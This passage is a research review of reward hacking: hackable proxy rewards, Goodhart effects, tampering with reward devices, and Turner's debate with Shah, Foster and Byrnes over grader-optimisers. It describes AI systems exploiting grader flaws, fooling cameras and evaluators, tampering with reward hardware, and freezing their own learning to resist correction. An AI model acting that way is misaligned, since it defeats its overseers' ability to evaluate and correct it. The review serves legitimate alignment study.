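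Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, because this proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of two plans, even though it omits the kitchen.

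The proxy is no longer safe when the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy returns are 1 and 0.9, while the true returns are 1 and 1.9, so the two functions rank the policies in opposite order.

The main result generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. The proof is short for policies that can toss a weighted coin before a run and remember the result. If two functions R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and each gives different returns to at least some policies, then one policy is best under both functions and another is worst under both. Suppose the robot follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As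 λ rises from 0 to 1, the return of this mixture rises steadily from the lowest to the highest under both functions. Any other policy therefore has the same return as the mixture at some λ under R₁ and at some λ under R₂. If these two values differed, say 0.4 under R₁ and 0.6 under R₂, the mixture at 0.5 would have a higher return than that policy under R₁ and a lower one under R₂, which would make the pair hackable. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the functions rank all policies identically.

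Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to reach the same conclusion for policies that cannot remember a coin toss, and show that the conclusion still holds when only policies that nearly maximise the proxy are considered. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always a non-trivial unhackable pair.

Under this strict definition, a proxy fails if a harmful switch exists, regardless of its size and of whether any training run would make it. Nearly every imperfect proxy therefore fails, including many that engineers have used successfully. The paper acknowledges this conservatism, but suggests that learned reward functions are best viewed as aids to policy learning rather than as specifications to optimise. That view is close to Turner's comparison of reward to a chisel, although the paper reaches it by examining what happens when someone does optimise a proxy.

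### Where a proxy stops helping

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why this often happens with proxy rewards. The explanation concerns the path to the optimum as much as the optimum itself.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of these coordinates, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so a reward function acts as a direction in this space. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and for any reward function, at least one policy at a corner is optimal.

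Suppose that a robot divides its time between sweeping, polishing and idling. The true reward is 2 for sweeping, 1 for polishing and 0 for idling, but the proxy gives 1 for sweeping and 2 for polishing. The possible policies then form a triangle. If the robot always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it takes this route:

| Share of time sweeping / polishing / idling | Proxy reward | True reward |
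|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 (start) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 (edge of the triangle) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 / 1 / 0 (proxy optimum) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first the robot replaces idle time with polishing, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once no idle time is left, it can raise the proxy only by giving up sweeping, which lowers the true reward. The optimum correctly shows that the robot will neglect sweeping, but it doesn't show that the robot passes through a better policy on the way there, or that the final policy is still better than the starting one.

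The directions of these two rewards are 60 degrees apart. A designer who knew only that the angle was no more than 60 degrees could still find a safe stopping point. While the route stays within 30 degrees of the proxy's direction, any true reward within 60 degrees of the proxy must rise or stay level. At the edge, the route turns 60 degrees away from the proxy, which is more than 30, so the designer should stop there. Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall. Such a rule gives up some possible gains and requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

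To measure how common the problem is, the researchers generated grid worlds, cliff walks, branching trees and random environments, and blended pairs of random reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. This gave them 30,400 data points. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They call this "common (albeit not universal)", which is fair, but their opening claim of "high probability" is harder to reconcile with that figure.

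They calculated the policies by value iteration, so the 19.3 per cent figure reflects how pairs of reward functions diverge as optimisation increases, unaffected by chance in exploration. They expect most learning algorithms to follow roughly the steepest route, and experiments in which language models optimise a learned reward produce similar curves.

### Small average errors and large losses

Engineers who train a network to predict the reward usually check its average error on a set of examples. Karwowski and colleagues point out that a reward function can be accurate on its training data and still fail to produce good behaviour, because optimising a policy against it changes which situations occur.

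In a variant of the maze example, a network trained on 20,000 pictures replaces the person at the camera. It scores all of them correctly except one, in which it mistakes a glint on the dead-end wall for gold and gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.00005. The optimal policy under the learned reward walks to the glint and looks at it for the remaining twelve moves. This earns 12 from the network but delivers no gold, so the true return is 0. The best possible policy delivers the coin, for a true return of 1. The difference between these true returns, called regret, is 1, the largest possible value.

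A reward function whose error is small everywhere guarantees small regret. If the error never exceeds ε for any situation and action, the score of a twenty-move run is wrong by at most 20ε. The score may understate the best policy by 20ε and overstate the chosen policy by 20ε, so regret cannot exceed 40ε. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1, the error must be at most 0.0025 everywhere.

The average error on a test set gives much less assurance. If the rarest picture makes up one part in 20,000 of the test set, its error can be 20,000 times the average. The designer would have to push the average error below about one eight-millionth to get the same guarantee, and even that would not cover situations missing from the test set. When the data cover every situation, a low enough average error does ensure low regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest situation that a policy could seek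 out.

### Means mistaken for ends

Some errors in a learned reward come from how people make choices. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy, and an assistant that watches her concludes that she enjoys vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) constructs a small environment in which this kind of mistake is disastrous.

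The environment has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal, and M, a large number, in the terminal goal. The agent can stay or move. When it tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal. Another move takes it to the terminal goal, from which it returns to the common state.

Let ε = 1/98 and M = 101. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It collects a reward of 101 − 1 = 100 over those 100 steps, an average of 1 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1 per step.

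Suppose the proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20, or 5.05. Staying there now earns 5.05 per step, while continuing round the cycle earns (5.05 + 101)/100, or about 1.06, per step. Staying is therefore optimal under the proxy, although it is the worst policy under the true reward. An instrumental reward of just over 1.02, about one per cent of the reward for the terminal goal, would be enough to cause this.

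A common method of reward learning can produce a far larger error. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and researchers infer the rewards by assuming that people choose according to the rewards within each stretch. If people also consider what is likely to come next, they will favour a stretch that ends at the instrumental goal, because a large reward is one step away. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method then learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward, given unlimited comparisons between single moves that connect all the states.

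With the numbers above, the learned rewards are 0, 98 and 100, up to a constant added to all three. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 98 per step, while the full cycle averages 1.98. Blending these values with the true reward is also dangerous, because a weight of just over 2 per cent on the values is enough to make the worst policy optimal. Reward shaping can use the same values safely, because shaping gives an agent nothing extra for staying put.

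This optimum is a better guide to training than the button in the maze, because the instrumental goal lies directly on the way to the terminal one. A learner looking for the real reward will pass through the trap and earn a realised reward of 98 on every visit. Someone auditing the training record could find the fault only if they recognised that reward as an error rather than sensible encouragement for making progress.

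### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) moves from one small example to a general bound. It considers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A designer knows which outcomes are good and sends the agent a proxy reward, r̂, that carries limited information about the true reward, r*. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so the bound assumes that the agent reaches the formal optimum.

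They call performance catastrophic if expected true reward falls below a threshold V†. They set this threshold no higher than the best result available from a policy chosen in ignorance, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. For comparison, they let an agent perfectly optimise a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. V̄ is the best average true reward obtainable this way, and σ̄ is its standard deviation. Their first theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires

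I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two weighted coins are. One coin has a V† chance of heads, and the other has a V̄ + σ̄/2 chance. For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. When p is tiny, most of the good outcomes a designer might name will be unavailable, so the designer has to describe a great many.

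With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2, and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.33 bits, and the proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Any designer could supply that much. The bound becomes prohibitive only with more extreme numbers. For a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and logs, the paper suggests that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

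The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. People's preferences are not independent in this way, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but the agent still can't learn about one group from another. The paper leaves richer forms of generalisation to future work. This limit on generalisation is the assumption most open to dispute, because training on human feedback depends on generalising from examples.

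By contrast, another of their theorems shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than the best ignorant policy, however small the limit on the information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It covers agents that stay close to a safe starting policy, as companies often arrange when they train language models. In the abstract, they claim that the results apply to any objective from a modern industrial pipeline. In the conclusion, however, they note that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with frozen weights, which do not explicitly optimise such an objective in use. It remains an open question when frozen systems are safe.

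### Tampering as the optimum of every physical reward

Turner's essay makes the most sweeping claim about optima. Suppose designers want a real-world procedure that outputs high numbers only when good things are happening. The procedure must run on a physical device, and tampering with the device could raise the output above whatever it reaches when the AI system does what the designers want. For any agent that can affect enough of the world, a search for the maximum output therefore ends in tampering, or in something equally unrelated to the designers' wishes that scores even higher.

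A penalty for tampering may not help, because it lasts only until the agent controls the device that outputs its reward. Suppose honest work earns 1 per step over 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,000. An agent that tampers gets −10 per step for the 100 steps it takes to break in, then sets its own reward to 10 for the remaining 900. Its total is −1,000 + 9,000 = 8,000. If 10 is the largest number the device can output, any penalty above 80 per step would make honest work the better plan. If the agent can also raise that limit, no fixed penalty is large enough.

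The optimum also depends on how much the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work is worth about 100 and tampering about −268, because the penalties come early and the gains come late. Turner's argument covers only agents that maximise average reward or barely discount the future. It also would not apply to the maze robot if the robot could not reach the computer that records the presses.

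Turner also considers the human brain, whose reward circuitry has a bad optimum in this sense. He cites a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found stimulation at nearly full strength intensely pleasurable, and over two years she neglected her family and her health to keep pressing the control. Most people never come close to that optimum, so its existence predicts little about how they live, but this woman moved a long way towards it once she had a direct means of stimulation.

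If Turner is right, almost no physical reward has a safe optimum, whether it carefully measures human welfare or counts paperclips, so checking for a safe optimum cannot help a designer choose between rewards. The result is still alarming for a system that searches for the highest output, because improving what the reward measures would not remove the incentive to tamper. It gives the designer a reason to keep the system from searching that way, or from reaching the device that produces the reward.

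An imagined opponent in Turner's essay replies that one gameable objective can be less gameable than another. Turner answers that such differences do not matter in the limit, since strong enough optimisation breaks both objectives. That is a fair reply to someone who defines alignment by the limit, but real systems stop short of it. In the sweeping example, the true reward at the edge depends on the angle between proxy and true reward, and a designer can try to reduce that angle even if both rewards would eventually lead to tampering.

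Designers can also calculate the optimum over only the plans that don't interfere with the device. In the maze, if the button is locked and the camera can tell gold from brass, only plans that fetch the coin get the full return.

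## Whether a reward function must be a robust grader

A lock on the button and a better camera would close two routes to an undeserved reward in the maze. If the robot searches for such routes, the designer has to close all of them, including those nobody has thought of. A reward function that left the robot no such route to find would be a robust grader, where a grader is any procedure that scores plans, actions or outcomes. In three essays from late 2022, one written with Garrett Baker, Turner argued that the need for a robust grader comes from a particular way of designing AI systems. He thinks designers should abandon that design instead of looking for a robust grader.

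### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

Turner's running example is a system that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. In the design he criticises, an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers find a good grader and then train the actor to care only about the grader's scores. Turner calls such an actor a grader-optimiser.

The term "grader-optimiser" describes what drives the trained system's choices. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun grades plans, but he is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

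An actor that wants only high scores will prefer whichever plan scores highest. Some plans, which Turner calls adversarial inputs, will score highly because of a flaw in the grader. The actor has reason to look for them, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. If every grader of real-world plans has such flaws, a capable enough actor will end up with a plan that exploits the grader and may have nothing to do with diamonds. It can do this without tampering with the machinery that computes the score. If the grader were the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would look for plans that would mislead Einstein.

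This is a severe case of the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. The harm depends on the errors. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's errors independently follow the same curve. On average, the top-scoring plan has a score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29. The grader overrates it by a factor of two, but it is still much better than a plan picked at random.

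Rare, enormous errors are much more dangerous. The maze robot chooses among four directions twenty times, so it has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible plans. Suppose the grader scores nearly all of them correctly on a scale from 0 to 10, but mistakenly gives one plan in a billion a score of 10 million. Someone who compares five random plans will find an overrated one about once in 200 million attempts. A system that checks every plan will find about 1,100 of them and choose one every time.

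A correspondent whom Turner does not name argued that people have to live with the curse, since the best course is still to take whichever approach looks best. Turner replied that a small error is not the same as a maximal one. His argument needs graders whose worst errors are very large, as in the example of the trillion plans, while the correspondent's advice suits the bell-curve example. A statistical remedy for the curse is to distrust unusually high estimates. Turner quotes an objection from the Arbital article "Goodhart's Curse" that the rule for how much to distrust them is itself an estimate, and that a wide enough search can be expected to find the rule's flaws too.

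He supports the premise that real-world graders always have flaws mainly with examples. If the grader is a group of people who spend 5,000 years thinking about a plan, there is probably some long sequence of commands that would impair their thinking and make them return a huge number. If the grader is a formula that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now, the easiest way to get a high score may be to make a great many diamonds exist briefly on that date. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

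The difficulty does not seem to depend on the goal. Turner lists making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing noughts and crosses, and thinks that a superintelligent actor would exploit the grader in every case. If the complexity of human values were the obstacle, moving the strawberry should be easier. He concludes that the problem is the design.

This is a generalisation from failed attempts, and it has exceptions. One correspondent pointed out that a grader would have no flaw to exploit if it gave a score of 1 to sitting in a chair and chewing gum in an extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. He also expects adversarial inputs to cause little trouble when the actor has only a few possible actions. Noughts and crosses belongs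 on his list only if the actor can make plans about the world outside the game, because the rules are a perfect grader for a program that can only place marks on a board.

### The candy value

We can describe a system that cares about diamonds themselves using Turner's definition of a "value" as an influence on decisions. His example is a person who values candy. On his account, this person has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. The person would still value candy if they didn't salivate at the word, or if the hunger needed to set off a habit changed a little. Two people can also both value candy while having slightly different concepts of what counts as candy.

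These habits do not have to judge every possible plan correctly. They direct the person's planning, and no other part of the person searches for the input that would activate them most strongly. Turner therefore thinks that it makes no sense to literally maximise a value. A search for whatever most strongly activates the candy habits would probably find something strange that is not candy, even though the person really does like candy.

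He adds that a system able to reflect on its own thinking would avoid its own weak spots. Suppose the diamond-maker could think in detail about a superintelligence skilled at persuading anyone who imagines it. If it foresees that doing so would lead to it being deceived and making few diamonds, it has a reason to work on diamond synthesis instead. A grader-optimiser that foresaw the same thing would expect a high score and go ahead.

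Such a system can still make mistakes. One commenter imagined a boy who values hard work, reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claimed only that the boy is not looking for errors in his own judgement, whereas a grader-optimiser looks for errors in the grader.

Turner also sketched the diamond-maker as a short program. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, accepts the first one predicted to yield more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. The program therefore contains a grader and selects for higher scores. It differs from the design he rejects in how many plans it considers and where they come from. A hundred rounds would cover at most 500 changes. If these were random picks from the maze's trillion plans, the chance of including a flawed one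 would be about one in two million. But a planner's suggestions aren't random, and they may cluster around the flaws if it has learned to suggest the kinds of change that its grader rated highly before.

Another commenter asked whether a person who searches widely enough eventually becomes a grader-optimiser. Turner said no, as long as finding a highly rated plan remains a side effect of pursuing something else. He suggested that one sign of a grader-optimiser is a strong desire to be handed the plan they would rate highest of all, which they would want to carry out at once. Someone who cares about diamonds might be curious about that plan but would have good reason not to trust it.

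Turner said he was not criticising the use of a grader in training to instil a concern for diamonds. His argument therefore supports the conditional claim that a reward function must be a robust grader if the trained system is going to search for whatever scores highest under it. Whether trained systems do that is a separate question. If they don't, the designer still needs to know how accurate the rewards must be for the right value to form.

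### Four demands on a reward function

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "robust". Let R(x) be the reward that the apparatus would give in situation x, and U(x) the reward that the designers would want it to give. A designer could demand that the two match:

- in every situation that occurred in training;
- in new situations that could come about in ordinary ways;
- in every reachable situation where the agent could predict a mismatch;
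- for every possible input.

The critic in the December 2022 thread, apparently Steiner, distinguished two kinds of new situation. Some are "out of the dataset", meaning that they are missing from the training data although the data strongly imply that they could arise. One example is a series of videos that teaches knitting. Others are "out of the generator", meaning that they have no coherent reason to happen and would turn up only in thought experiments or deliberate searches. His example was a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes people into enjoying kicking puppies. He wanted the reward function to work in situations of the first kind, such as one where the system has hidden a diamond from its evaluators.

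The demand about predictable mismatches comes from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. In an interview quoted in Turner's CHAI essay on inner and outer alignment, Christiano said the objective would ideally capture exactly what humans want. After reading a draft, he clarified that the match need not be exact. According to Turner, Christiano asked only that reward track what people want across reachable states closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two diverge.

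A reward function can meet this demand and still have a record full of errors. Suppose the computer in the maze adds or subtracts 0.1 from every reward, with equal probability. Every recorded reward is then wrong, but the robot cannot exploit the errors because it cannot predict their direction. A reward function can also fail the demand when every recorded reward is right, if the robot knows of a trick that it has never used. The demand becomes stricter as the agent learns more, so a reward function that meets it for a clumsy robot may not meet it for one that understands cameras.

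Turner's "robust grader" comes closest to the demand about every possible input. It is slightly weaker, since a grader may misjudge harmless plans as long as no bad plan outscores the best good one. But the grader has to meet this standard for every plan the system is clever enough to consider, and Turner calls it unrealistic to maintain that while the system becomes superintelligent. The critic had asked for much less, a reward function that was "not maximally robust, merely way better than the state of the art". Most of Turner's objections to robust graders therefore do not apply to the critic's request.

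They still disagreed. When the critic said that rewards should stay correct in ordinary new situations, Turner replied that he thought he disagreed, and asked why that was necessary. He had already asked which difficult situations the rewards would have to get right for a diamond-maker to turn out well, because he worried that people discussing robustness lose track of what level of it they mean. Which situations matter is a good question to ask whenever someone demands robustness, and the critic's examples of freezing software and cubic zirconium partly answer it.

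A designer who has to plan ahead can't easily separate the requirement about situations that occurred from the one about ordinary new situations, although the first looks much easier to meet. If 50 kinds of situation could plausibly arise but haven't yet, the reward function might be wrong about five of them. If each has a 2 per cent chance of arising in any round of training, the chance that at least one of those five arises is about 10 per cent in the next round and about 64 per cent over ten rounds. Since the designer doesn't know which situations will occur, the practical way to get a correct record is to have a reward function that is right about most of what could plausibly happen.

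Turner would concentrate this effort on the early and middle stages of training. He argues that a superintelligent system that did not want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, after which the reward function's output would not matter. Early errors may therefore become permanent. In the CHAI essay, he accepts that a system whose bad values have settled could probably avoid the updates that would correct them.

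The same essay reports a stricter standard from Daniel Ziegler, an alignment researcher who wants to be able to grade every possible training situation the system can understand, and wants the system's decisions to be at least adequate in every situation after training. Turner doubts that anything meets the second condition, and suggests that even Gandhi would probably go on a killing spree in some situation. He prefers a system that starts out kind, wants to remain kind and avoids situations in which it would behave badly.

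Turner also worries that pursuing complete robustness could do damage. A system might already care about people, and its trainers might generate situations in which it would leave the laboratory without permission. In one, they convince the system that someone outside is dying and that there is no time to ask. It leaves to help, and they penalise it. The update makes it less likely to help the next person who seems to be dying. He calls this concern mostly theoretical, and it is an objection to careless penalties rather than to testing.

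### The watcher who is never fooled

Turner's CHAI essay tests these demands with its own maze example. A robot learns to reach a gold coin at the end of each maze while a person watches through one-way glass. The person presses a reward button whenever the robot seems to have touched the coin honestly. Suppose training succeeds, and the robot reliably goes for gold coins and ignores silver coins and other yellow objects. The person was still not a robust grader, because the robot could have replaced the window with a convincing display of itself touching gold while it really touched a silver coin, though it never did.

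| The rewards must be right | Does the watcher meet the demand? |
|---|---|
| In every situation that occurred | Yes |
| In ordinary new situations | Only while the robot could not plausibly set up a display |
| Wherever the agent could predict a mismatch | Only until the robot understands that a display would fool the watcher |
| For every possible input | No |

A watcher who could not be fooled would have given the same rewards in these runs, and so produced the same network, as with the locked button in the earlier maze. Turner is therefore right that the fake display did no harm. The example proves that a good result does not require a robust grader.

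Turner stipulates that training produced a robot that wants gold coins, so his example does not show how likely this good result was. The rewards in these runs also fit a robot that wants any metal disc, or one that wants the watcher to see gold. Turner acknowledges the ambiguity but says it does not matter for his purpose, which is to get the robot to learn what the designers had in mind, by whatever means.

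The essay's reply on this point comes from a dialogue Turner wrote between himself and an imagined Evan Hubinger. The real Hubinger called it "a pretty reasonable representation" of his views. The imagined Hubinger agrees that, if the robot has learned to want gold coins, the designer technically need not worry about adversarial inputs. He expects that in practice the designer would have to supply more rewards to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training. He points to an incident in which a system trained on human feedback fooled a camera. Turner said he read that incident differently but did not pursue the point. By this stage, the two agree about what is logically necessary but disagree about how often training will succeed without extra protection.

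### Imperfect values and imperfect graders

DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gave the fullest reply to Turner's argument, in a series of comments. The first is almost certainly his, since another participant cites it as Rohin's. Several later comments continue the same argument and appear to be his too.

Shah thinks nearly every alignment proposal shares a risk. People supply information about what is good, and this information influences which plans the system carries out. If something goes wrong along the way, the plans are strongly selected for something slightly different. In a grader-optimiser, this produces a plan that tricks the grader, while a system with values of its own ends up with slightly wrong values. Shah agrees that tricking the grader is a real danger, but he objects that Turner describes it at length and then compares the grader-optimiser with a system whose values have turned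 out well.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She can make him care about hard work, or make him care about her evaluation of his work. Turner argues that a very clever child who cared about her evaluation would discover how to manipulate her judgement. In reply, Shah asks why the mother wouldn't get a child who almost has the right value. Such a child might value doing difficult things, so he would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

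The same can happen with diamonds. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, and the system would learn to favour plans that produce pictures. Or the trainer might reward a system that made real diamonds while thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and that system could later cover the universe in quartz.

Turner answered that values need not be perfect. If an odd value controlled a person's decisions whenever they saw a certain QR code, they would probably live much the same life as before. He also thought that a system with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection. In his view, though, a grader that badly overrates even one plan could ruin everything once the search is wide enough. Shah accepted that a system with either set of values would be fine, but he doubted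 that training would reliably produce either system.

The candy example does not settle this, because missing habits and shifted thresholds leave a value weaker or patchier but still directed at candy. Pictures and quartz are the wrong targets, and a system that competently pursues the wrong target will not correct itself. Turner has shown that values can tolerate gaps, but Shah's examples are of misdirection, and rewarding the wrong thing is an obvious way to cause it.

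They also disagreed about whether a grader-optimiser works against itself. Turner had objected that one part of the design tries to trick the grader while another tries not to be tricked. Shah pointed out that the same conflict arises between a designer and a system with imperfect values. He imagined a diamond-maker that finds a more efficient process which leaves some impurities. The system has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its drive for efficiency conflicts with its concept of a diamond. Turner replied that such a system may stumble on an error but wants to avoid it, while a grader-optimiser seeks errors out. Shah answered that a system can recognise an error in its own standard only if it has some further standard to judge by, and that a grader-optimiser could have one too.

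Vivek Hebbar, another participant, had suggested what that further standard might be. A system might aim at some ideal that its own evaluator only approximates. The evaluator could then account for the fact that it probably overrates some terrible plans, and give a low rating to the plan of searching for whatever it rates highest. Turner liked this as a description of how people treat their own judgement, but he doesn't think people contain such an ideal, only many small influences on their decisions.

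Charles Foster seems to have written the clearest defence of Turner's side. He argued that a grader-optimiser succeeds only if designers train it to pursue the grader's scores and also find a grader that it cannot exploit. A system that values diamonds succeeds if designers train it to make decisions according to how many diamonds will result. Both designs require instilling the right concept, and "diamond" is unlikely to be much harder to instil than "the grader's score", so the second design has one fewer difficulty.

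Shah thought this count was correct but misleading, because he traced both difficulties to a deeper one, accurately evaluating the plans a system produces. Designers who cannot do this during training will sometimes reward bad plans and instil the wrong values, and being able to do it amounts to having a robust grader. So on his view, anyone who solves the problem of instilling values has more or less solved the other problem too. When Foster wrote about what a system ultimately cares about, Shah answered that he himself cared about "the actual outcomes in the world". He invited Foster to describe a disaster that could happen with a grader-optimiser and had no equally likely counterpart for a system with values.

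Shah admitted that his argument was loose, because evaluation that is 80 per cent of the way to perfect might be good enough to instil values, while a grader-optimiser might need more than 99 per cent. Turner's case depends on this gap being wide, and there is some reason to expect that it is. To instil a value, trainers have to judge the plans that a system comes up with while it is still learning, whereas a grader-optimiser needs correct scores for every plan it will ever consider, including those it thinks of after it has become much more capable than the people who built the grader. But neither Shah nor Turner offered a measurement of the gap, so its size in training is only an estimate.

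Shah also thought the grader could have more help than Turner allowed. Turner pictured a grader that sees only a finished plan, which might contain a long DNA sequence with no explanation of its purpose. Shah would let it see the reasoning that led to the plan and the system's whole training history. A good grader would also refuse any plan that made the system much cleverer without making the grader cleverer. He did not think a system with values of its own could safely skip these precautions, since many people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains.

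Foster and Shah ended with similar views. Foster hoped that designers would learn to read the reasons behind a system's decisions, and Shah said that this would count as accurate evaluation in his sense. They agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better. Foster still preferred systems with values, because a grader-optimiser would need a permanent external restraint that it had no incentive to maintain. Shah leaned the other way if forced to choose. He argued that people don't yet know what values they would want a system to have, and might prefer one that follows a process they approve of.

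### Simple graders and wide searches

A shorter reply to Turner's last essay is probably by Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, because Turner's answer calls its writer Steve. Byrnes thought that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, consider only a plan's consequences and face an enormous range of possibilities. A grader could instead compare a plan with a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, and take a weighted average. Deleting a few of the patterns would not change how well it worked, so a system with a grader can also have the tolerance for gaps that Turner had found in the candy value. A grader could also mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, whatever its expected results.

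Byrnes then compared three versions of the same concept: diamonds as the programmer understands them, as the AI system understands them, and as the grader understands them. A system that values diamonds directly goes wrong where its concept differs from the programmer's, and a system that serves a grader goes wrong where the grader's concept does. In both cases, the programmer sees the system exploiting an odd case that nobody intended, while from the system's point of view it has found a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes wrote that this conflict is "just off-stage" in Turner's version because the story leaves out the programmer.

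After they had talked, Turner blamed the disagreement on his own unclear writing. On 26 December 2022 he added the definition of a grader-optimiser as a system whose main or only goal is the grader's output. His criticism therefore doesn't cover a system that merely uses a grader while it plans. Under the second of the three essays, a commenter, probably also Byrnes, had already pointed out that everybody does what their own evaluation favours, which is close to a tautology, but only some people try to get favourable evaluations. Turner had replied that he kept expecting to find a point of disagreement and did not really find one.

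The clarification makes Turner's argument narrower and easier to defend. The argument gives designers a reason not to build systems whose goal is a high score, but it leaves open how good a reward function must be to avoid accidentally producing such a system, or one that values quartz.

### Graders under deliberate attack

Experiments bear most directly on Turner's premise that a determined search will find flaws in any learned grader. Go is a favourable setting for a defender, because the rules are exact and the best programs play far better than any human. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of protecting KataGo, one of the strongest programs, against opponents trained to beat it. They trained it on positions built by hand to resemble known attacks, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and changed the type of network. Some defences stopped known attacks,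 but none withstood newly trained opponents.

Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that models checking answers against a reference solution could be made to accept responses with no real content. Retraining a judge on examples of empty responses made it much more resistant to them. This protects against a known weakness, but the Go results are a reason to search for new ones before relying on such a judge to score a system that optimises for high scores.

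Both results support Turner's doubts about graders that face a determined opponent. They are less relevant to the critic's more modest demand. An opponent trained to beat KataGo can do so by steering it into positions that hardly ever arise otherwise, but in ordinary games KataGo still judges positions well enough to beat the best human players.

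## When training finds the errors in a reward function

The opponents that beat KataGo found its weaknesses because training rewarded them for winning. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train an opponent against the reward function, but the policy can end up in a similar role. Its actions determine which situations the reward function scores next, and each update makes behaviour that received an unusually high reward more common. If the reward function gives too much reward for something the policy does occasionally, the policy will do it more often, and some variations on it may receive even higher rewards.

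The strongest reply to the view that only realised rewards matter is that the training record is not a fixed sample that a designer can check once, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward function rewards too highly. Both views accept that an error has no effect until it changes a reward.

Both flaws in the maze work this way. Each run that ended with the brass disc had an above-average return, so training made such runs more likely. A robot that wanders into the dead end and bumps the button once gets 1, the same as for fetching the coin. If it arrives a move earlier and bumps the button twice, it gets 2, and further small improvements can lead to the optimum of twelve presses. If the button instead gave a single reward of 12 after twelve presses in a row, and nothing before that, the highest possible return would be the same, but a robot choosing among four directions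 at random would complete the sequence about once in 17 million attempts.

In a case at OpenAI, this process continued from one model to the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model that scored outputs higher if they mentioned goblins or other mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, several of which became fixated on the subject. For this to happen, mentioning goblins only had to raise the score, even if another topic would have raised it more.

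### Information leakage

In the thread under *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner's critic called the effect of faults such as frozen software or a stray cubic zirconium "information leakage". Rewards for finding diamonds are meant to carry information about diamonds, but they also carry information about the evaluator, and the system learns from both. The critic expected this to give the system values with more unintended optima, though not necessarily the evaluator's own.

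The argument doesn't need the word "optima", because each fault affects the system through a realised reward. Turner could accept this and still maintain, as he did, that he had avoided the need for a robust grader.

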